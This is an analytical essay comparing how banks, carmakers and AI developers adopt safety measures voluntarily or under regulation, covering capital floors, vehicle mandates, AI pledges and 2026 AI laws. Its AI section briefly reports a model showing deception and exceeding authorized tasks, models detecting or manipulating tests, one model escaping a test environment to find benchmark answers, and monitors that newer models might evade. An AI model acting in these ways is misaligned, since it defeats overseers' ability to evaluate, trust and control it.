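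A bank can understate its risk modestly and often avoid the penalty. If daily results follow a bell curve, a bank that understates its value at risk by 10% should expect about 4.5 breaches a year. In about half of years it would have four or fewer, so it would keep the lowest multiplier and need 10% less capital than an honest bank.

### Why regulators allowed models

Banks can arbitrage fixed weights too. Under the 1988 accord, loans to a strong multinational and a struggling small company both had a weight of 100%, so a bank needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent to either. Suppose the bank earns $1 a year on $100 lent to the multinational, after funding costs and expected losses, and $2 on the same amount lent to the small company. Its return on capital is 12.5% on the safe loan and 25% on the risky one, so it has an incentive to keep the risky loan and sell the safe one.

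Banks did this on a large scale, as David Jones described in *Emerging Problems with the Basel Capital Accord* (2000). Two kinds of arbitrage needed no model. In one, banks packaged loans and sold them to investors, often keeping much of the risk while removing the loans from the capital calculation. The other used the accord's zero weight for unused credit lines of up to a year, which made a 364-day line cheaper for a bank than a 366-day one.

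A regulator can also choose the wrong risk weight. European banks could give Greek government bonds a weight of zero, but in 2012 private investors had to accept a cut of more than half in the bonds' face value.

Banks usually know their customers better than regulators do, and their models can distinguish safe borrowers from risky ones. Tying capital requirements to a bank's own estimates also gives it a reason to collect better data. The German evidence is consistent with these advantages, because a model can rank borrowers correctly and still underestimate all of their default rates. But it shows that a bank's better knowledge is of limited use to a regulator when the bank saves money by reporting lower default rates.

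### The output floor

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on a compromise. Banks could keep many of their models, but their total risk-weighted assets could not fall below 72.5% of the figure under the standardized approach, in which regulators set the weights. The limit is called the output floor:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of (model total) and (0.725 × standardized total).

For the $1 billion loan book, the standardized total is $1 billion and the model total is $500 million. The floor raises the model total to $725 million, which increases required capital from $40 million to $58 million. A model can lower the bank's capital requirement by at most 27.5% from the standardized level, however optimistic its estimates are.

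The floor has no effect on a bank that understates its risk but stays above the floor. For a bank already at the floor, the standardized weights determine how much capital another loan needs, so the bank again has an incentive to choose the riskiest loans within each category. Because the floor applies to the bank's total, cautious estimates in one part of the business can offset optimistic ones in another.

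### The rules in December 2026

The European Union has applied its version since January 2025. Its floor began at 50%, is 55% in 2026 and will reach 72.5% in 2030, with concessions for some mortgages and company loans until the end of 2032. At 55%, the bank in the example needs only $44 million. Britain is due to start at 60% in January 2027 and also reach 72.5% in 2030.

The largest American banks already face a tougher limit on their models. They calculate their capital requirements once with models and once with fixed weights, and must meet the stricter result, according to *Regulatory Capital* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. In the example, the stricter result is $80 million. In 2023 regulators proposed much higher requirements, but the banks fought the proposal and the regulators later abandoned it.

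In March 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the federal deposit insurer proposed different rules. The largest banks would use a single calculation, with no internal models for loans. They could still use models for trading risk, with a standardized method as a fallback, according to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026). Unlike in the EU and Britain, the 72.5% floor would not apply to those trading models (Forvis Mazars, *Basel III*).

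Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, voted against the proposals. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*, Barr (2026) points out that the standardized result would become a cap on the requirement for trading risk instead of a floor. A bank's model could then lower its requirement but never raise it above the standardized result. Banks would therefore still use their own models in the business where Begley and colleagues found underreporting, and with weaker limits. Barr also says that the Federal Reserve has cut its supervisory staff by more than 30%, which leaves fewer people to check the models.

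He calculates that the proposals, together with changes to stress tests and a separate borrowing limit, would cut capital requirements for the biggest banks by 6%, or $60 billion. The agencies expected a modest fall and stressed that capital would remain far above its level before the financial crisis, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026).

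Supporters again cited the cost of capital. Christopher Waller, another governor, said that capital requirements "are not free" for customers or the economy (Waller (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*), and his colleague Stephen Miran warned of reduced lending (Miran (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, argued that the largest departure from the Basel standard would be ending the use of models for loans, which makes American requirements higher than those of foreign rivals (Bowman (2026), in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*). Her argument is consistent with Barr's figures, because the total requirement can fall even if the method for loans is stricter.

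The Federal Reserve's board approved the proposals six to one (*Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*, National Mortgage News). On December 1, Bowman told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*, Reuters). The board has scheduled the final vote for December 10 (Gayed, 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*).

Barr fears that weaker American rules could start a "race to the bottom" among regulators. Britain has already postponed its rules by a year to see what the Americans would do. The EU has twice delayed its new rules on trading risk, most recently to January 2027, so that its banks would not face them before their American competitors did.

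## How well the size of a cost predicts voluntary adoption

Banks resist higher capital requirements because capital is expensive, and carmakers made a similar objection to air bags. Their complaints suggest that firms adopt cheap safety features voluntarily but expensive ones only when the law requires it. The US car regulator, NHTSA, reasoned this way when it required electronic stability control. Its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007) gives the technology's "relatively high cost" as a reason for a mandate.

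### Stability control and rear cameras

Stability control brakes individual wheels to keep a skidding car on course, and a rear camera shows a reversing driver what is behind the car. Carmakers had sold each for about 12 years when NHTSA issued a rule for it, so the two can be compared at about the same age.

| | Stability control | Rear cameras |
|---|---|---|
| First model year | 1995 | 2002 |
| Rule issued | 2007 | 2014 |
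| Deadline for all new cars, with a few exceptions | September 2011 | May 2018 |
| Cost per car | $479, or $111 with antilock brakes already fitted | $132 to $142, or $43 to $45 with a screen already fitted |
| Share fitted before the rule | 29% of 2006 vehicles | 46% of 2014 vehicles, as standard |
| Share expected without the rule | 71% of 2011 vehicles | 59 to 73% of 2018 vehicles |

The first model years come from the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024), and the 46% is an IIHS estimate that Automotive Fleet reported. The costs and forecasts come from NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis FMVSS No. 126 Electronic Stability Control Systems* (2007) and *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014).

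At full cost, stability control was more than three times as expensive as a camera. Yet NHTSA expected similar shares of new cars to have each feature 16 years after it first went on sale.

Stability control and cameras differed far more in safety than in cost. NHTSA expected stability control to save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every vehicle had it, or about one life for every 1,800 to 3,200 vehicles sold. It expected cameras to save 58 to 69 lives a year, or about one for every 230,000 to 280,000 vehicles. If buyers had simply weighed safety against price, stability control should have spread much faster.

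Drivers use a backup camera whenever they reverse, whereas stability control may not activate for years. Steve Buckley, a Chrysler engineer, told Automotive Fleet that customers had been asking for cameras "even without the NHTSA rule." Many cars also had a screen already, which cut the cost of adding a camera by about two-thirds. Cameras mainly protect people outside the car, so their adoption shows that a feature can spread even when it mainly protects others, if the driver gets some other use from it. Drivers may also have wanted to protect their own children, since the driver in these accidents is often related to the victim.

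Carmakers planned to leave stability control off 29% of their 2011 vehicles. The size of the cost probably did discourage them from fitting it to cheaper cars. The rule added an average of $90 to the cost of a passenger car but only $29 to that of a light truck, because nearly all light trucks were due to have antilock brakes by 2011, while more cars needed both antilock brakes and stability control. NHTSA suggested that buyers might not pay for benefits to other motorists. That is a weaker explanation, because by the agency's own estimates, crashes involving more than one vehicle accounted for at most 17% of the lives the rule would save.

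The camera rule had a much worse ratio of benefits to costs. NHTSA expected it to cost $546 million to $620 million a year and bring benefits worth $265 million to $396 million, though it thought the benefit figures left out much of families' grief. The agency had little choice but to issue the rule, because Congress had ordered one. By the deadline in May 2018, 97% of new light vehicles had cameras, according to an IIHS estimate cited by 24/7 Wall St. (2018).

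Features can also spread without any federal requirement. Blind-spot monitoring went on sale in 2007, and by 2023 it was standard on 52% of models and optional on another 38%, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute. By contrast, headlights that swivel in curves were standard on 15% of models in both 2015 and 2023, with a dip in between. The institute notes that cars could earn the top IIHS headlight rating without them, which may have removed a reason to fit them.

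### The 2016 braking pledge

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a car is about to hit something. It first appeared on 2006 models, and nine years later it was standard on only 6% of models. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised IIHS and NHTSA that they would put it on at least 95% of their lighter vehicles by 2023 and of all their vehicles up to 10,000 pounds by 2026.

The automakers kept the promise in full. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that the last to finish was Stellantis, which put automatic braking on all its heavier vehicles built in the year to August 2026. By the 2023 model year, the system was standard on 78% of all models.

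The automatic braking pledge fits the case in which adopting a feature is worthwhile only if rivals adopt it too. Each company knew that its main competitors had accepted the same cost, and all of them reported their progress publicly. A carmaker that dropped out would also have put its IIHS awards at risk, because these now require automatic braking as standard equipment.

But the carmakers had pledged to meet only a very low performance standard. A system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph in either of two tests, one at 12 mph and one at 25 mph, so a car could pass the faster test and still hit the target at 15 mph. The pledge also set no separate quota for heavier vehicles, so a company could have left many of its large pickups without the system and still reached 95% overall.

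Many carmakers did more than they had promised. By 2023, automatic braking that detects pedestrians was standard on 77% of models, almost as many as had any automatic braking. IIHS partly credits its pedestrian test, introduced in 2019. The test's public grade, like the pedestrian score in Euro NCAP's ratings, gave carmakers a reason to protect people who were not their customers.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) is much stricter. It requires all new light vehicles to have automatic braking, a collision warning and pedestrian detection that works in the dark, and to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. The rule came 18 years after automatic braking first went on sale, when most new cars already had the equipment. Its cost is therefore mostly the cost of improving existing systems, which is not closely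 comparable to the cost of a complete camera or stability control system.

Carmakers objected to the rule's performance requirements. NHTSA clarified some points in November 2024 but refused their other requests. In January 2025 their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. Much of the dispute is about whether cars can meet the standard without braking when they shouldn't. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that the lawsuit and a regulatory freeze left companies unsure whether the rule would take effect.

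On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says that 2025 models still struggled to avoid collisions consistently at high speed and in low light. In early December the proposal was still open for comment, so the 2029 deadline remained in force. A safety group called the delay unnecessary and found it odd that the government was also speeding up approval of self-driving cars, which rely on automatic braking (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

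Some carmakers are closer to the standard than others. *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (Axios, 2026) cites AAA research that found braking for pedestrians at night had improved by 2025 but still varied a lot between models. Buyers can check that a car has automatic braking but cannot easily tell how well it works on a dark road. The pledge achieved the most on what buyers could check, and the government and the industry are still arguing about the rest.

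### Comparing the industries

The next table compares these features with examples from the other industries. For cars, it gives cost as a share of the average 2019 car price, which was about $27,000 based on Simons's figures. The costs are NHTSA's estimates for mass production, in 2019 dollars, and early buyers often paid more. Airlines and refineries already had safety regulators, so the last column describes what firms did where the rules left them a choice.

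| Feature | Size of cost | Paid | Visible to buyers | Who is harmed | What firms or buyers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear cameras | 0.6% of car price | Once | Yes, in daily use | People behind the car | 46% of 2014 vehicles |
| Seat belts | 0.8% of car price | Once | Yes | Occupants | 11 to 14% of Ford buyers in 1956 |
| Front air bags | 1.4% of car price | Once | Yes, but not how well they work | Occupants | GM built 10,321 cars with them in three years |
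| Stability control | 2.3% of car price | Once | On the list of equipment | Mostly occupants | 29% of 2006 vehicles |
| Simulator training for the 737 MAX | 7 to 8% of Boeing's profit per aircraft | Once per aircraft | To airlines, not passengers | Passengers and crew | Boeing resisted it until 2020 |
| Greasing a jackscrew | Probably tiny per flight | Repeatedly | No | Passengers and crew | Alaska Airlines stretched the interval from 500 to about 2,550 hours |
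| Flare at Texas City | Up to $89 million, 6% of what the explosion cost | Mostly once | No | Workers and neighbors | Never connected to the unit that exploded |
| Bank capital | 0.6 to 0.9 points on yearly funding costs for ten more points of capital | Every year | As a ratio the bank calculates | Lenders, borrowers and taxpayers | Fell from over 50% of assets in 1840 to 6 to 8% in the 1940s |

Among the four car features, the cheapest was the most widely adopted voluntarily, but the most expensive was adopted more widely than the two in between. Outside the car industry, the size of a cost predicts adoption even less well. Greasing a jackscrew costs very little, but it was still neglected. Boeing could have afforded the discount it would have owed Southwest if the 737 MAX had required simulator training, but it still worked to avoid that requirement.

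Visibility fits the table better, since firms cut back or avoided all four features that the people at risk could not see. But two of the four were also recurring costs, and cutting back or avoiding most of them could harm people who had no part in the decision, so the table alone is not enough to separate these influences. Comparing pairs of similar decisions within one industry is more useful because much else stays the same.

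**Visibility.** When IIHS ran its small-overlap crash test only on the driver's side, most of the small SUVs that did well there protected the passenger less well. This is the cleanest of the comparisons because the cars, their buyers and the kind of injury were the same for both sides. Protecting the passenger equally well was probably cheap, so cost is unlikely to explain the difference.

A small recurring burden can keep people from using a safety feature even when they are the ones who benefit. Wisconsin's law put seat belts, a one-off cost, in most of the state's new cars, but only about a quarter of the people in those cars wore them. Comparing installation with use is imperfect because the carmaker installs the belt, while the motorist has to wear it.

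After deregulation, airlines went longer between engine overhauls, and Alaska Airlines went longer between greasings of the jackscrew. Passengers could not see either change. Engine trouble shows up early, but the problem with the greasing intervals became clear only after a crash. When the consequences of a mistake are delayed, managers lose the warning that would lead them to correct it, even if they care just as much about safety.

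**External harm.** Chemical companies in Responsible Care may have reduced their accidents, which were costly to them, but they did not cut pollution faster than other companies. This is the weakest of the four comparisons because the accident estimates are uncertain and the size of the cost may explain some of the difference. Carmakers also adopted cameras and pedestrian detection, which protect people outside the car, so external harm does not always prevent adoption.

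The size of a cost still affects how hard a firm will fight a rule and which cars get a feature first, since a fixed cost is a larger share of a cheap car's price. A visible feature that costs 1 or 2% of the price can spread without a law, though this may take 15 years or more. Even a very small hidden cost seems to be worth cutting if it recurs every year.

### Cheap belts and expensive air bags

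Seat belts are the clearest exception to the rule that cheap safety features spread without mandates. Nash first installed them in 1949, but American manufacturers did not agree to make them standard until 1963. As a share of a car's price, belts cost about a third as much as stability control, yet they took roughly as long to reach most new cars and needed help from state laws to do so.

Seat belt uptake was low partly because buyers had to ask for belts. Studebaker found that many people who would not order a belt would accept one that came with the car. This complicates the comparison with cameras, since many cameras came in packages that buyers wanted for other reasons.

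Manufacturers voluntarily add expensive safety features to luxury cars largely because the cost is small relative to the car's price. The Mercedes air bag, for example, added only 2.5% to the price of a 500 SEL. The collision-avoidance systems that the Highway Loss Data Institute tracks also began on a small number of luxury vehicles. Rich buyers pay for the expensive early units, and the cost then falls enough for manufacturers to include the features in ordinary cars.

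Volvo's decision to make seat belts standard is harder to explain, and nothing in the table would have predicted it. The car was an ordinary family model, no law required the belts, and there was little customer demand for them.

### Famous cases and pending laws

Eight features are too few for a statistical test, and they are not a fair sample. The examples of hidden costs come mostly from disaster investigations. If a refinery replaced its open stacks in 1992 and never had an explosion, no federal board would have written a report about it. The table therefore probably exaggerates how often firms neglect safety features that nobody can see.

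The car figures are flawed in a different way, because carmakers often knew that a law was coming. Congress ordered a stability control rule in 2005, before carmakers gave NHTSA the plans it used for its 71% forecast. According to WardsAuto, Ford and Toyota said they would fit the system to every model two years ahead of the proposed deadline. A 2008 law required NHTSA to finish a rule on cameras by February 2011, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *NHTSA Finalizes Rule Requiring New Vehicles to Possess Rear Visibility Technology*. The agency finished three years late, and carmakers kept adding cameras in the meantime.

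NHTSA tried to account for the law's influence in its camera forecast. It estimated that without the rule, 73% of 2018 vehicles would have had cameras if the market alone explained their growth, and 59% if the market explained only half of the latest increase. NHTSA thought 73% more likely, but it could not measure the law's influence, and the one-half share was a guess. It made no such adjustment for stability control. Even the braking pledge was made under some government pressure, since NHTSA helped negotiate it and could have proposed a rule if the carmakers had refused.

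## What carries over to AI developers

Companies that develop advanced AI can also save money or time by leaving out safety measures that no law requires. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not keep cutting safety to get ahead of each other. They thought regulation, lawsuits and customers already made drug companies pay for more of the harm they caused. AI companies faced weaker versions of all three.

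*The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (Hunt, 2020) found limited evidence of a race to the bottom as aviation companies began to use AI, and some evidence of a slow race to the top, according to the Longterm Wiki. Hunt favored starting with uses such as route planning and predictive maintenance, where mistakes are less dangerous than in flight control, according to a summary by Gupta (2020). But aviation had a strict safety regulator long before it had modern AI, so Hunt's finding is weak evidence about companies that release one model to millions of people for almost any purpose.

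### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost capability of building an AI system safely rather than by the cheapest route. For one model, a simple version is

alignment tax = F + vn + πd + L,

where F is the one-off cost of safety research and testing, v is the cost of monitoring one response, n is the number of responses, π is the monthly profit from the model, d is the delay in months, and L is the profit lost because the safer model can do less.

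Suppose, with invented numbers, that research and testing cost $60 million, monitoring 300 billion responses costs $30 million, and lost capability costs $20 million. If the model would earn $150 million a month, delaying its release by two months costs another $300 million, nearly three-quarters of the total. Ford did not face this kind of cost with seat belts, because a car with belts could go on sale as early as one without them.

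A developer that waits two months loses much less if every rival waits too, because its customers have no newer model to switch to. Askell and colleagues point out that a company in the lead can secure scarce hardware, data and researchers. They accept that being first is not always an advantage, since later entrants can build on the leader's research.

OpenAI recently accepted a delay when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision it confirmed in September (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had shown more deception in tests and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. Customers waited only weeks for a replacement, as GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). A model that deceives its users is also a worse product, so the decision does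 not show how much OpenAI would give up to protect people who are not its customers.

The Chinese developer Moonshot gave up some capability in Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The released model solved 81% of tasks in a test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without the cuts. It still scored 65.7% on a coding test, just behind the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It is unclear whether the change reduced the model's coding ability, because there is no coding score for the uncut version.

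The safety gain was modest. Moonshot's previous model had solved 33.3% of the hacking tasks, so the company gave up about a sixth of the improvement over that model. An attacker could also download a rival open model from DeepSeek, which solved 85.7%.

Part of the alignment tax should fall with scale, as the cost of air bags did. A developer can spread the cost of research over more users, and rivals can copy a published method free, as carmakers could copy Volvo's belt. But each new model needs new tests, so the cost per response also depends on how long the model is used. In the example, $60 million of research and testing costs 20 cents per thousand responses if the model lasts six months, and 5 cents if it lasts two years at the same rate of use.

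Monitoring resembles greasing a jackscrew more than installing an air bag, because it is a recurring cost and customers would probably not notice if a developer cut it.

### What customers can judge

Customers will pay for safety that makes a model more useful to them. In Moonshot's own stress test, the share of false claims fell from 23.4% to 8.3% from one model to the next. Users can benefit from fewer false claims every day, much as drivers benefit from a rear camera. But they cannot easily tell whether the model would help a stranger attack a hospital's computers, and they gain little if it refuses to help.

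Independent groups have started to grade AI developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that only three of the seven companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. Another group, SaferAI, gave the best company 34% for risk management. Crash ratings measure how well a car protects a dummy, but these grades cover a company's practices, so a developer could improve its grade with better documents without changing its models.

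### Who pays for an accident

A major AI accident could harm many people who had never used the product and cost more than the developer or its insurer could pay. New York's RAISE Act counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The law's strictest duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and for a developer of that size, $1 billion is two years' revenue. Askell and colleagues warn that companies may give too little weight to losses they couldn't pay for.

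Developers have been reluctant to accept liability in advance. *紐約AI監管開第一槍* (張, 2026) reports that at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google mostly avoided saying whether their companies should be legally responsible for harm. They also would not promise to automatically block any release that had not passed independent safety tests.

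A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw or change it for every user at once, which is much faster than recalling cars. But nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In May 2024, 20 AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a pledge to withhold models that pose unacceptable risks, but each company decides for itself which risks are unacceptable. The carmakers' 2016 braking pledge, which also had 20 signatories, specified a test and a deadline, so outsiders could count how many cars complied.

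Anthropic had already made a stricter promise in its 2023 policy, which committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

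Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if careful developers stop, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research. This argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep selling its models, but it would be a good one if rivals did continue after careful developers stopped. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

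OpenAI has a conditional policy too. The company wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

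Conditional promises can help if each company can see what the others are doing. Anthropic, for example, has promised to follow its stricter recommendations when it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. But a single holdout can release the others from their promises. If a developer will follow stricter recommendations only when all four of its rivals do, and each rival has an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all four do is about 66%.

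Developers have also shown restraint without waiting for their rivals. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to vetted organizations because the model could find security flaws. CSIS notes that no authority could have forced that decision and that another company might have chosen differently. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

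On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared standards that would require all developers to show that their safeguards were adequate before their models crossed each of a series of capability limits. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI did not specify the limit or what a developer must do to pass. A pledge on those terms would lack anything like the test speed in the braking pledge.

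### What the laws require in December 2026

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on the most capable AI models. The table compares the duties each law places on the largest developers.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Strictest duties apply to | Models that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, or that the EU's AI Office designates | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations | The same as in California |
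| Testing by outsiders | Expected under a voluntary code, with exceptions | Optional, but the developer must disclose its extent | Optional, with disclosure |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

According to the AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models*, the EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, follow copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, report incidents and protect them from attackers. The Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice. The code calls for outside evaluators, but a company can do without them if a similar model is already considered safe enough or if the company cannot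 find suitable experts.

SB 53 (text published by Counsel Stack) requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The developer defines its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and explains how it will respond when a model reaches them. It must summarize its risk assessments when it releases a new model and must not make materially false statements about them. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), the law also protects whistleblowers, and the state's attorney general enforces it.

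New York requires a similar framework and adds registration with a new state office. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A $3 million fine is only 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest developer that must register.

All three laws are largely management-based, because they require a safety process and leave the technical choices to the developer. Compliance is also largely self-assessed, since the developer runs most of the tests and judges the results. A supervisor can compare the forecasts from a bank's own risk model with later defaults, but a forecast that an AI model will not cause a catastrophe is much harder to check.

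SB 53 binds a developer to the promises in its own published framework, which gives it a legal reason to promise little. The developer can also weaken those promises if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But anyone can read and compare the frameworks, whereas members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program sent their reports to their own trade association.

As with the first federal car standards, leading companies were already doing much of what the AI laws require. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for these laws. OpenAI has published a document explaining how its existing practices fit SB 53 and the EU code, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because it left developers flexibility. The laws may therefore do more to restrain a careless newcomer than to change what the leaders do.

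An early version of the RAISE Act would have barred the release of high-risk models, and a draft of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but both provisions were dropped before the bills became law. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains that Illinois kept compulsory audits in its own law, SB 315, which starts in 2027.

New York is also hiring people to enforce its law. Its attorney general announced a dedicated unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A new research center is due to have more than 80 researchers test advanced systems and help review developers' frameworks. If that happens, New York will have far more expertise than OSHA had for inspecting refineries before the Texas City explosion.

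The United States had no general federal law on private AI systems as of early November. Five companies have agreed to let a federal center test models before release, but participation is voluntary. A draft bill in Congress would override state laws on AI development for three years. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) says the state laws could act as a national standard in practice, but could also face federal challenges.

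### What a regulator could measure

A regulator can test a car's roof by putting weight on it and seeing whether it holds. For catastrophic AI risks, Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will make the model safe. It therefore recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, but admits that people may disagree about what counts as one.

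In September 2026 OpenAI proposed something similar, borrowing the safety case from other industries. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* concedes that safety cases are difficult to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

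Models may also behave differently when tested, and Anthropic warns that they may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. In August 2026, Moonshot's K3 escaped from an isolated test environment and found a benchmark's answers online. When carmakers strengthened only the side of the car that IIHS tested, the institute could crash the other side, but changing the test would not work on a model that recognizes every test.

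Accident records are also of limited help. *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (University of North Dakota, 2025) describes how airline workers can report hazards anonymously and without punishment, and how analysts pool the reports to look for warning signs before a crash. California and New York exempt AI developers' incident reports from their public-records laws. One part of New York's definition of a critical incident covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) only if someone dies or is injured as a result, so it leaves out a theft that has not yet hurt anyone, the sort of early warning that airline reports provide.

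A regulator could write more specific requirements for preventing misuse. Developers already block requests for help with weapons, check who gets access to a model, and protect it against theft. These safeguards can fail, but an inspector can confirm that they exist and try to defeat them. No comparable safeguard is known to keep a highly capable model from pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

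### Rivals under other governments

Askell and colleagues warn that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so a national rule may lead governments to compete for them by weakening regulation. Banking regulators faced the same problem in the 1980s, but the United States and Britain had leverage because foreign banks needed access to New York and London. The EU has similar leverage over developers that want European customers.

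A government has much less control over open-weight models. It can stop an unsafe car at the border, but people can copy a model's weights across one. Moonshot removed hacking material, which shows that a developer outside the United States and Europe may voluntarily make some sacrifice for safety. DeepSeek's model scored higher, which shows that one company's restraint achieves little if a close substitute remains available.

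### The case against early mandates

John Bailey argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Critics of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, were similarly concerned that its fixed computing threshold could come to cover routine models and miss smaller ones with dangerous capabilities (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

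A badly chosen safety standard can do harm. One of NHTSA's crash tests encouraged carmakers to install air bags powerful enough to kill children. A law requiring one method of training AI safely could likewise keep developers using a poor method, or take up researchers' time with tests that no longer matter.

Uneven enforcement could also backfire. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes a warning that responsible developers might follow the rules while others rush ahead, putting the responsible ones at a disadvantage.

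These are strong objections to requiring a particular technique, but weaker ones to independent audits, which can change as the technology does, or to a power to stop a dangerous release. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes both. Regulators would still have to decide when a model is too dangerous, and they could stop a useful one by mistake. Waiting also has risks, as the long delay over air bags showed.

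### Which lessons carry over

| Lesson from the older industries | Does it apply to AI? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Firms neglect protection that buyers cannot see | Yes | Customers cannot judge what a model would do for someone else |
| Firms can follow a safety process on paper and still neglect safety | Yes | Developers set their own thresholds and run most of the tests |
| Recurring safety spending is easy to cut | Probably | Few outsiders would notice weaker monitoring |
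| A shared rule makes it cheaper to adopt safety | In part | It prevents a costly delay relative to rivals, but only those the rule reaches |
| Costs fall as production grows | In part | Methods are easy to copy, but each new model needs new tests |
| Ratings can make safety profitable | In part | They suit reliability better than rare harm to outsiders |
| Firms can recall a dangerous product | In part | This works for hosted models but not for open weights |
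| Regulators can learn from accident statistics | Not yet | Serious accidents are too few, and the reports are confidential |
| A mandate can require a proven device | Mostly not | Some protections against misuse exist, but there is no settled way to control a model's goals |

The last two answers could change. The record of GM's first air-bag cars gave regulators some evidence that the air bags usually worked. Developers could build a similar record for a monitoring system by using it across several generations of models and sharing reports of its failures. They would still need to show that the system worked on the newest model, which might be better than earlier models at evading it.
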